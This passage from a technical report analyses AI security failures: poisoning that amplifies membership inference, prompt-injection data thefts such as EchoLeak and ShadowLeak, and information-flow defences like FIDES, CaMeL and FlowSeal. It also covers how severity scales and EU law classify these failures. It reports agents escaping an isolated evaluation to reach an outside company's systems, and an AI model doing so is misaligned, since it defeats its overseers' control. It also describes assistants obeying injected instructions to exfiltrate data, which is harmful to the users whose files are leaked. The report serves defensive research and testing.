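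A guarantee that protects one patient may not protect the model, even against poisoning. If an attacker controls $k$ records, differential privacy limits the records' combined effect to a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, again leaving $\delta$ aside. With VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ of 2, one planted sequence can make any behaviour at most 7.4 times as likely. Souly and colleagues tested an attack that used 250 documents, for which the factor is at least $e^{500}$, so the guarantee gives no useful protection. Clipping and noise might still weaken such an attack in practice. Some of the studies that Duddu and colleagues reviewed found that private training made models more resistant to poisoning, but a later one attributed the improvement to the settings for clipping and noise.

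## Attacks that use one failure to cause the other

Souly and colleagues poisoned language models to change what the models wrote. Poisoning can also cause a leak, by helping an attacker learn more about other people's records in a model's training data. A leak can lead to a wrong decision too, if what the attacker learns about a model helps them fool it. In the hospital, the outsider's hidden instruction caused an unauthorised action that sent out a patient's record. Separate evaluations can miss all of these attacks if the people testing for each kind of failure assume that the other has not happened.

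### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

In *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), an attacker could add examples to a training set once, and afterward could only query the finished model. Without poisoning, the LiRA attack detected 7 percent of members of the CIFAR-10 training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Adding eight poisoned images aimed at a particular target, about 0.02 percent of the training data, raised the detection rate to 59 percent. To detect half of all targets, an attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24 percent without poisoning, but only 0.05 percent with it.

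Poisoning also made it easier to recover text. The researchers hid a six-digit number in a collection of Wikipedia articles and trained a language model on it. An attacker working from the model's outputs needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number. After adding 64 poisoned sentences, the attacker needed 230. Tramèr and colleagues express such results as exposure, in bits:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

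where $N$ is the number of possible secrets and the rank is the position of the right one in the attacker's list of guesses. With a million possibilities, the medians correspond to 6.8 bits without poisoning and 12.1 bits with it. An attacker who guesses right the first time scores 19.9 bits.

The poisoned examples work by increasing the difference that one record makes to the model. Adding copies of the patient's record would not help the insurer, because the model would become very confident about her message whether or not the hospital had also supplied her record. Tramèr and colleagues prove that an attacker can do better against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. The attacker can arrange the votes so that the target's own record decides the outcome. The classifier then gives the right label if the record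 is in the data and a wrong one if it isn't, so membership inference succeeds every time. Attacks on neural networks follow the same principle, but without that certainty.

Poisoning most affected the records that were otherwise safest. A hospital that ranked its patients by exposure to ordinary membership inference could therefore misjudge which ones to protect.

Separate tests could easily miss this attack. Eight images in a training set of tens of thousands probably wouldn't change the model's accuracy noticeably, and a search for backdoors would look for a trigger that doesn't exist. A leak test on a model trained with clean data would give 7 percent. Even a leak test on the poisoned model would probably miss the attack unless the tester checked the targeted record. The hospital could find the problem without a combined score by letting a simulated attacker poison the training data, then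 running its usual leak test and reporting the usual true-positive rate.

Differential privacy covers this case because its guarantee holds for every possible training set, including a poisoned one. Ignoring $\delta$, the bound on membership inference allows a detection rate of 59 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 6.4. The result without poisoning would have suggested only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.2. Training the model with $\varepsilon = 2$ would limit the insurer's detection rate to about 0.74 percent at the same false-positive rate, with or without poisoning.

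The attack assumes that the attacker can choose both the examples and their labels. In the hospital, an outsider can write messages, but nurses assign the urgency. Tramèr and colleagues left attacks with correct labels to later work. The assumption is more realistic if two hospitals train a model together. They might use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets them train on both sets of records without either hospital seeing the other's. A hospital that contributes half the data and chooses it maliciously can reduce the errors of membership inference by a factor of eight across all of the other's records, without breaking the cryptography or departing from the agreed procedure.

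### Copied models and adversarial examples

In 2017, Papernot, McDaniel and four co-authors gave the best-known demonstration that a copied model can help an attacker cause wrong decisions. They queried a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind and trained their own model on the answers. They then made adversarial examples that fooled their model and sent these to MetaMind's, which misclassified 84 percent of them. This worked because an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same task. The researchers saw only the labels the classifier chose, so hiding its confidence scores would not have stopped them.

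A test for model extraction might not have found a problem, because a rough copy of a digit classifier would not count as a serious theft. A robustness test that gave the attacker full access to the model would have been more useful, since an attacker can rarely learn more from a copy than from the original. The tester should also try adversarial examples made on other models, because obscured gradients can make a model look safer than it is. With both precautions, a test for wrong decisions covers the attack without measuring the leak.

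Attackers of language models often don't need a copy of the model. Some of the searches that Nasr and colleagues used to break published defences revised earlier attempts based on the model's replies.

### EchoLeak and similar data thefts

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain a company's confidential files by sending one email to an employee. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to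 the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything and would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had installed several safeguards, including a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers and a list of sites the software could contact. The researchers bypassed each one. They reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both disclosed it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

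Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused an actual theft of data from an AI system in commercial use, though the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024. It allowed an attack that also began with an email and had Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox. The victim then had to click a link to send the information out, while EchoLeak was new in needing no click. Microsoft repaired the earlier flaw in July 2024.

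*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the user's inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained it. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked in all their repeated tests. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers might have seen no sign of the theft.

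The wrong decision can come long before the leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which an instruction planted in a document or website got ChatGPT's Mac application to store a false entry in its long-term memory. From then on, the application sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker. A tester who started each test with an empty memory and stopped after one conversation could see the false entry but would miss most of the leak.

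A simple leak test probably could not have found EchoLeak. Outsiders had no access to Copilot, so a tester posing as one would have got no answers. The employee was entitled to read the files, so showing them to the employee was not a leak. A test of whether Copilot obeys instructions in emails could have found the cause. But the link filter and the software that displayed the answer, which are not part of the language model, determined whether the data could then leave the company. To see the leak, a tester had to send the email, ask an ordinary question as the employee and watch what left the network.

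### Hijacked agents and leaking agents

In these thefts, the agent followed an instruction it should have ignored, and this caused a leak. Either failure can occur without the other. An agent that follows an outsider's instruction might cancel appointments or book an expensive hotel, which reveals nothing. It might also try to mail a record to the outsider and fail because the mail program blocks the message.

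An agent can also leak information when nobody has planted an instruction, for example by misunderstanding what the nurse wants or including too much in a reply. Agents may also break into other systems on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation on an internal evaluation but broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that no outside attacker directed them. The agents reached the internet through a shared service for fetching software, and they also used it to exchange information between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A test for prompt injection would not have predicted the break-in, because there was no injection.

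A tester who attacks the hospital's assistant should therefore record separately whether the assistant followed an unauthorised instruction and whether information reached someone with no right to it. Suppose the hospital sends 100 messages with hidden instructions. The assistant follows 30 of them, and in 12 of those cases a record leaks. In another 100 attempts, people with no right to a record ask for it directly, and eight get it. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions might reduce the number followed from 30 to five and the resulting leaks from 12 to two, but leave the eight other leaks unchanged. A mail program that checks recipients might prevent all 20 leaks, but the assistant would still follow the 30 hidden instructions and cancel appointments. If the hospital saw only the total, 20 leaks in 200 attempts, it could not tell which repair it needed.

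### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built on the two kinds of label described earlier, an approach known as information-flow control. Every item has a label $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of people who may read the item and $t$ is 1 if the item is trusted and 0 if not. When the agent combines two items, the result gets the label

$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = \big(R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2)\big).$$

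Suppose the patient's record is trusted, and only the patient, her nurse and her cardiologist may read it. The outsider's letter is untrusted, and only the outsider and the nurse may read it. Anything the assistant writes after reading both is untrusted, and only the nurse may read it.

A tool call is a request by the language model to do something outside the conversation, such as send mail. Before carrying one out, FIDES makes two checks. If the action has consequences, the call and its details must be trusted. If the call sends information to anyone, every recipient must be permitted to read it. The table applies both checks to the hospital's assistant.

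| Proposed action | Permitted readers | Trusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the record to the outsider, as the letter instructs | Nurse | No | Both checks block it |
| Cancel another patient's appointment, as the letter instructs | Nothing goes out | No | The trust check blocks it |
| Mail the record to the insurer, after misreading the nurse's request | Patient, nurse, cardiologist | Yes | The reader check blocks it |
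| Mail the record to the cardiologist, as the nurse asked | Patient, nurse, cardiologist | Yes | FIDES allows it |

Labels alone would make the assistant nearly useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so designers have to assume that all of them did. Once the assistant had read one stranger's letter, everything it did in that conversation would be untrusted, including mailing the record to the cardiologist.

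FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. That model receives only a placeholder, such as "letter 1", which it can pass to a tool without reading the letter. If the plan depends on the letter's contents, a second language model with no tools reads it, and FIDES can restrict that model's answer to a fixed form. For example, a nurse might ask the assistant to book an appointment if the letter requests one. The second model returns only yes or no, and the hospital can decide that this small influence is acceptable. The outsider might get an undeserved appointment, but one bit is not enough to specify a patient and an address.

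FIDES does not stop every wrong decision. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction that makes the second model return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, and both checks allow this. The designer could also require the message's content to be trusted, but then the agent could never summarise a stranger's email for anyone.

### Security and lost tasks in FIDES, CaMeL and newer systems

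CaMeL, the defence in which Garby and colleagues found a leak, separates planning from reading more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026) write in *SPA* that one language model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads anything untrusted. Another model, which has no tools, interprets untrusted text as the program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy. These policies can express finer rules than a pair of labels, but someone has to write each one correctly.

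Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, also plans first. It checks the labels throughout the plan before carrying out any of it, and it keeps labels on information that the agent stores for later. Their example is an invoice that contains a malicious instruction and the attacker's bank account. An agent saves the details on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. Even if the agent ignores the instruction and plans only steps the user wanted, it can still pay the wrong account. In the hospital, a forged letter could give a new address for the cardiologist. The letter would contain no hidden instructions for a detector to find, but if the assistant sent the next record to that address, the planted fact would cause both a wrong decision and a leak.

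*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents Elba, whose agents write each step as a short Haskell program. Elba rejects a program before running it if it uses forbidden operations, and an existing library checks labels while the program runs. Unlike CaMeL, Elba lets an agent read data and then decide what to do next. Even a part of the agent that has read untrusted text can still use tools, within the limits set by the labels.

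The table compares each of these systems on AgentDojo with and without its checks. Task completion is measured without an attack and, in the first two rows, averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

| System | Model | Successful attacks, without and with checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 84% and 42% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 21 and 0 | 61% and 50% |
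| SPA | GPT-5.4 nano | 4 and 0 | 53% and 29% |
| CaMeL, Slack tasks only | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 and 0 | 76% and 29% |
| Elba, Slack tasks only | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 and 0 | 76% and 43% |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the studies used different models and tasks. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the checks stopped every attack on an ordinary agent but halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES completed more tasks because its placeholders left more conversations trusted, although the placeholders confused GPT-4o. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES was 16 percentage points ahead of an ordinary agent with the same checks.

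A cautious owner might want to lose some of the lost tasks. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what the file says, which is also what an attacker wants. The system could send blocked actions to a person for approval, but Costa and colleagues warn that people grow tired of frequent requests. A nurse who has approved forty harmless messages may not read the next one closely.

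The perfect scores against attacks depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark uses it. That is reasonable for testing the mechanism, but a hospital has no list of the places where attackers will hide instructions. If the hospital wrongly labelled a referral form as trusted, an instruction in the form would pass the trust check, though the reader check could still prevent a leak.

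The table also shows that standard benchmarks now reveal little about these defences. Without its label checks, SPA's design stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Adding the checks stopped those four but reduced task completion from 53 to 29 percent. Zhou and colleagues found that current models resisted all 105 standard attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks without any policy. Attackers who adapt to a defence do far better than the standard attacks, so these results could lead a hospital to underestimate the checks' protection and decide that it isn't worth the large drop in task completion.

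Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by assuming the injection works. They modified Elba so that any part of the agent that read the attacker's text received it as its only instructions. They ran the 105 cases seven times for each of four models. Without policies, the attacker succeeded in 16 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 runs led to a violation. AgentDojo counted 29 of them as successful attacks because the agent visited a fixed web address, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and found the visits revealed nothing. The agents completed 40 to 48 percent of the users' tasks with policies and 67 to 76 percent without.

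This experiment is a good model for testing the link between the two failures. It assumes the model has wrongly obeyed an instruction and measures whether the rest of the system prevents harm, so the result doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's wording was. However, it covers only one of AgentDojo's environments, and the people who ran it also designed Elba. The same is true of their comparison of Elba with CaMeL. With Opus 4.8, Elba completed nine of 21 tasks and CaMeL completed six. That difference could be chance, but Elba also completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL across the larger set of tests with attacks. Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL.

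### Leaks to a person who simply asks

All the attacks in these tests plant something in the material an agent reads. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that such tests overlook people who write to an agent and ask for private information without any hidden instruction. In one of their scenarios, a man's ex-wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from an agent that has access to it.

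Shim and colleagues started with a defence from earlier work, written instructions telling the agent to check who is asking and wait for consent. Against it, attacks from the same work obtained only 1.9 to 3.0 percent of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues then tried three approaches that don't look like requests for information. The first presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. The second has the agent tidy a list of true and false claims, so the attacker can infer that whatever it leaves in place is true. The third sends the request and the disclosure through separate channels. They ran each attack three times on 105 scenarios and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked. Their own defence is called FlowSeal.

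| How the leak happens | Leaked with written instructions | Leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on a document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| What the agent leaves in place | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In the second attack, the agent does exactly what the ex-wife asked. Each deletion is correct, and the agent never writes down anything secret, so a tester who searched its messages for the diagnosis would find nothing.

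Shim and colleagues say that written instructions fail because the agent applies them only when it recognises a request for private information, and the attacker controls how the request looks. FlowSeal moves the decision into ordinary code. It labels each record with its owner, tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the attacker can't use the conversation to influence it.

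FlowSeal's guarantee holds only if the judging model's decisions are correct. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that approved everything, 24.9 percent of the items leaked in the joint-work attack. With a rule that blocked everything for unknown recipients, almost nothing leaked, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, compared with 72.4 percent with the judging model.

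FlowSeal also withheld information from people who were entitled to it. In another test, the person concerned agreed to the disclosure whenever the agent asked. Agents with the written instructions delivered 66.6 percent of the items, while FlowSeal's agents delivered 32.7 percent, mainly because they asked for consent less often. Comparisons of such defences should therefore measure permitted disclosures as well as leaks.

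Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, but they claim it would be vulnerable to their attacks because it leaves all enforcement to the language model. That description is inaccurate. The model only proposes a tool call, and ordinary code compares the labels and refuses the call if a check fails. If the ex-wife can read the shared document but is not a permitted reader of the diagnosis, the reader check should stop the agent from writing the diagnosis there, however she worded her request.

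Costa and colleagues could also reply that they had a different attacker in mind, since they assume that the user is honest and that attackers can only tamper with the data that tools bring in. FIDES would label an email from the ex-wife as untrusted, and the email could not lead to any action with consequences. But if a hospital let the public talk to the assistant directly, she would be the user, and FIDES would treat her messages as trusted. The version they tested checks tool calls but not replies to the user, so the assistant could tell her the diagnosis without breaking a rule. They note that a designer can extend the checks to replies.

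The tidied list is harder for FIDES to stop, because the attack relies on what an observer can infer from an agent's actions, a gap that Costa and colleagues left open. FIDES might still block the deletions if the hospital's policy treated every change to a shared document as a message to its readers. If the policy covered only text that the agent adds, the attack would probably succeed.

Nobody has yet run these attacks against FIDES. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their tests because they expect newer models and separate filters to deal with it. A hospital that chose either system based on its published results would know how it handles either hidden instructions or people who simply ask, but not both.

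## How severity ratings, standards and laws divide the two failures

A hospital that buys an AI assistant rarely tests it against attacks first. It relies on the vendor to fix the most important flaws, and on standards and laws to specify which attacks the vendor should have considered. Vendors, standards bodies and lawmakers have therefore all had to decide how to classify information leaks and wrong decisions, and they have done so differently.

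### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft publishes the scale it uses to decide how urgently to fix flaws that outside researchers report in AI systems. The ratings are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Microsoft sorts the flaws into three categories. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's answer without changing the model, such as prompt injection and adversarial examples. Model manipulation covers poisoning. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's normal interface to infer something about its training data, its parameters or other users' inputs.

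| Attack | What determines the rating | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, adversarial examples | Effect on security, and whether the victim has to do anything | Critical | None (a "content-related issue") |
| Poisoning | Whether the model affects anyone besides the attacker | Critical | Low |
| Copying a model | Sensitivity of the model | Critical | Low |
| Reconstructing a training record, or inferring an unknown detail in one | Sensitivity of the data | Important | Low |
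| Extracting another user's input | Sensitivity of the input | Important | Low |
| Membership inference | Sensitivity of the data | Moderate | Low |
| Extracting the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) | Nothing | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Microsoft appears at first to evaluate the two failures separately, with different criteria for each. It counts attacks on secrets only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", a threshold that it does not quantify or apply to the other attacks. Above that threshold, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is, and greater certainty does not raise it.

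Microsoft does not say whether it rates an attack by its average accuracy or by its accuracy against the people most exposed. An average can hide a few people whom the attack identifies with certainty. The order of the ratings can also mislead. Membership inference ranks below inferring an unknown detail about someone, which is reasonable for most datasets. But if every record came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was in the dataset would reveal their diagnosis.

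Microsoft's categories also separate some leaks from others. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out another user's data, Microsoft rates the flaw under inference manipulation. The rating is Critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and Important if the attack needs a click or more. If an attacker instead extracts the same data from the model by inference, Microsoft rates the flaw Important at most. Of the two leaks, only the one caused by a wrong decision can be rated Critical, and a hospital that looked only at the disclosure category would miss it.

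These rules give an odd result for the man with the rash. His reworded message discloses nothing and probably does not count as a privileged action on someone else's behalf, so it would be a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI. If he had poisoned the training data to get the same ranking, the flaw would be Critical, because the model makes decisions that affect other people. Poisoning is arguably worse because it can affect every later message, but the patient with chest pain waits just as long in both cases.

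Microsoft's original rule would have treated the two more alike. Microsoft introduced the categories in 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, promising a higher severity for manipulated answers that other users see or that feed into decisions affecting them. It also set a condition that would be hard to meet with many published attacks. The researcher had to show that a definite change to valid inputs consistently caused errors, with a demonstrable effect on security, rather than just find some inputs that a model gets wrong.

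According to the same announcement, the new disclosure category is called "inferential" because it covers secrets that an attacker works out from a model's answers. If someone downloads a model's parameters from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft rates that under its ordinary rules for information disclosure. This distinction is close to the one Glukhov and colleagues drew between a forbidden output and an inference, and it is independent of the distinction between leaks and wrong decisions.

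Copying a confidential model is the only attack in the disclosure category that can be Critical. Microsoft doesn't explain why it ranks this above reconstructing a confidential patient record. One possible reason appears in an earlier Microsoft guide, where Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) point out that a copy helps attackers prepare adversarial examples, and that copying a spam or malware filter makes it easier to evade. 0din also rates disclosure of a model's weights as "Severe" on its own severity scale for AI flaws. If the Critical rating is partly based on the wrong decisions that a copy makes possible, it already includes some of the harm from the other failure.

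As of May 2026, Microsoft was keeping its criteria for when a flaw needs a fix, although it expected researchers to find many more flaws (Microsoft, 2026).

### One technique under several goals

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks but does not rate them. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which NIST says depends on the organisation and the use. It has one list of attacks for predictive AI, which labels or scores things, and another for generative AI. The hospital's assistant is partly predictive and partly generative, because it ranks messages and also acts on them.

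The predictive list separates the two failures, with no attack appearing under both integrity and privacy. Integrity covers evasion, the usual name for attacks with adversarial examples, and several kinds of poisoning. Privacy covers membership inference, model extraction, data reconstruction and property inference, in which an attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. NIST uses "privacy" for what traditional computer security calls confidentiality, and includes secrets about the model itself.

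NIST's text cites two studies in which poisoning helped attackers infer properties of the training data, much as it helped Tramèr and colleagues identify individual records. But NIST's list includes no form of poisoning under privacy for predictive AI, so a team that used the list as test instructions would never check a poisoned model for leaks.

The generative list has no such separation. Three of its six integrity entries also appear under privacy: backdoor poisoning, direct prompt injection (where the attacker is the user) and indirect prompt injection (where the attacker plants text in something the model reads). Both forms of prompt injection also appear under availability. Direct prompt injection appears under misuse as well, a category that NIST added for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on what a model may produce. A jailbreak is a wrong decision if that means an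 output the owner would reject, but NIST keeps it separate from integrity.

NIST explains the repetition by noting that attackers can use one technique for different goals. For example, an outsider might hide text in a web page to make a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product or send out the user's files. NIST also describes a mixture of the two, in which the hidden text makes the chatbot persuade its user to reveal information the chatbot didn't already have, such as a name, and then pass it on.

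If a vendor tells a hospital that it has tested for membership inference, the hospital learns both the technique and the attacker's goal. "Prompt injection" names only a technique, so a vendor that says it has tested for it may have checked only whether hidden text could make the assistant book the wrong appointment, and not whether it could make the assistant leak patients' records.

Assigning each technique a single goal leads to inconsistent labels. Villa and colleagues put prompt injection under confidentiality in their table but under integrity in their text. Their examples of injected instructions include sending 1,000 dollars to a stranger and revealing a secret key, so either label fits only half of the examples. Similarly, the table lists data exfiltration, the extraction of hidden text from the training data, under confidentiality alone, but the text says that it also breaks integrity.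 Their single predicate works without these labels, but the table is a poor guide to what to test.

### How CVSS combines the two

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to score the severity of software flaws. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* describes it as an open framework owned by FIRST, an association of security response teams, and as the right tool for many AI security findings. The current version is 4.0, but many published scores, including those below, use version 3.1.

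Under version 3.1, an analyst rates the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as none, low or high. These ratings correspond to 0, 0.22 and 0.56, and a formula combines them:

$$\text{impact} = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A).$$

A second set of ratings describes how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. Further formulas combine both sets into a single score from 0 to 10.

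EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, has a published score of 9.3. Microsoft rated its effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none, so

$$\text{impact} = 1 - (0.44 \times 0.78 \times 1) \approx 0.66.$$

If Microsoft had found no effect on integrity, the impact would have been 0.56 and the score 8.6. The wrong decision that made the theft possible therefore added 0.7 points. It could hardly have added much more, because CVSS rates integrity by what an attacker can modify, and EchoLeak was meant to read data. CVSS scores what the attack achieved, and Copilot only enabled the theft when it followed the instructions in a stranger's email.

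The formula treats confidentiality and integrity identically, so an attack that let an outsider rewrite a company's files at will but read only a few of them would also score 9.3 if it were equally easy to carry out. One high rating gives an impact of 0.56 and two give 0.81, so a second serious failure adds less than half as much impact as the first.

A flaw's name is no substitute for these ratings. Two flaws in Microsoft's cloud services both have "information disclosure" in their names, but their ratings differ. Vulners' *Azure AI Search Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists a high impact on confidentiality and integrity, a low impact on availability, and a score of 7.3. Vulners' *Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance for SDK Users Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists an impact on confidentiality only, and a score of 4.7. Part of the gap exists because the second attack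 is harder to carry out. If it were as easy as the first, it would score 5.5. The remaining 1.8 points come from the first flaw's effects on integrity and availability.

CVSS partly addresses the objection that a single score hides which failure is serious, because analysts normally publish the separate ratings beside the score, as a string of abbreviations called a vector. A hospital can sort flaws by score and then check whether each one threatens its patients' secrets or its rankings. Version 4.0 also rates the effects on the flawed system separately from the effects on other systems connected to it, which suits an assistant whose mistake causes damage in a separate mail server.

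CVSS has no way to express uncertainty. Its confidentiality rating depends on how much protected information the attacker obtains and how much harm that information can do, but the insurer obtains only a probability. An analyst might rate the leak low because it revealed so little information, or high because the information concerned someone's cancer. Robustness is no easier to express, because a model that an attacker can fool on 5 percent of messages could easily receive the same integrity rating as one that can be fooled on 60 percent. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) makes the general point that attacks on AI often exploit probabilistic systems and are therefore harder to classify, report and repair.

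### Dangerous knowledge as a confidentiality loss

Some institutions would widen the definition of confidentiality considerably. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written at the software company Red Hat, proposes rules for handling flaws in AI models that anyone can download. It counts it as a loss of confidentiality when a model reveals information that it should not, according to its documentation. This includes personal information, intellectual property, and output that could cause widespread damage if the information in it is not public or generally available on the internet.

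Under this rule, a model that explains an unpublished way to make a dangerous pathogen fails on confidentiality. NIST would class the attack that obtained the explanation as misuse, and Microsoft would probably call the result a content-related issue. Companies that use different schemes therefore could not compare their counts of confidentiality failures.

The proposal makes some sense because a recipe for a pathogen, like other leaks, does harm because it is accurate. But a model might assemble the recipe from facts in public textbooks, in which case its training data contained no secret to reveal. A tester would also have to establish that the information was not already available, which for a dangerous subject takes an expert and a lot of searching.

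Basing confidentiality on a model's documentation creates another gap. If the developer never wrote down what the model should keep confidential, a researcher has less to report. The insurer case would be hard to report anyway, because few developers would think to write that a confidence score must not reveal who was in the training data.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues take a narrower view of integrity than most. They describe a loss of integrity as an attacker influencing the data within a model or poisoning it, and they give malicious fine-tuning as an example. The man with the rash changes nothing in the model, so his case fits this description poorly. It might be what they call a safety hazard, which is unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended scope, and which they would handle through a parallel process.

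They are mainly concerned with the division between security and safety, but their view also bears on leaks and wrong decisions. They want separate processes for security and safety because the two fields need different expertise, but they warn that managing them without coordination would leave some risks unidentified. They therefore ask the teams to exchange information whenever a loss of confidentiality or integrity might harm people.

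### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both failures in one paragraph, Article 15(5). Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, "confidentiality attacks or model flaws". Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act could well cover a system like the hospital's.

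Leaks fit awkwardly into this paragraph of the Act. It opens with a general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and the insurer alters none of these. It mentions confidentiality attacks only in the list of measures that follows, without defining them. However, one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) mentions membership inference alongside adversarial attacks.

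The Act is also more specific about measuring accuracy than about measuring cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, providers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics they used. They must also describe the level of cybersecurity they tested, but Article 15 prescribes no unit for it. A provider could report a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, or merely say that it had tested for confidentiality attacks. The paragraph does not specify whether the tests should be separate or joint.

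These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, as many medical devices do, it moved the start to 2 August 2028.

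The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already makes leakage a separate question. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Among other questions, the opinion addresses whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. It says that authorities must decide this case by case. A model can count as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

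The Board's examples of relevant tests include membership inference, inference of personal attributes, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction attacks. They don't include adversarial examples, because those have no bearing on whether a model contains personal data. A hospital could show that its assistant ranked every message correctly under attack and still have no evidence that the model was anonymous. If the model failed the leak tests, the GDPR would apply to the model itself, and the hospital would need a legal basis for sharing it with another hospital.

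"Insignificant" is as vague as Microsoft's "sufficient", but it reverses the burden of proof. Microsoft acts on a leak once an attacker can be confident enough, whereas a developer who claims anonymity must show that no reasonably likely attacker could succeed. If an attacker could establish even a few people's membership with certainty, that would matter a great deal to the developer's claim.

The GDPR bears on wrong decisions as well as leaks. It requires personal data to be accurate and secure, and it restricts significant decisions about people made without human involvement. But the Board's opinion treats what a model reveals as a separate matter with its own tests, while the AI Act requires providers to address leaks and wrong decisions under the same duty. From December 2027, a hospital that uses a triage system in the EU may need evidence for both laws.
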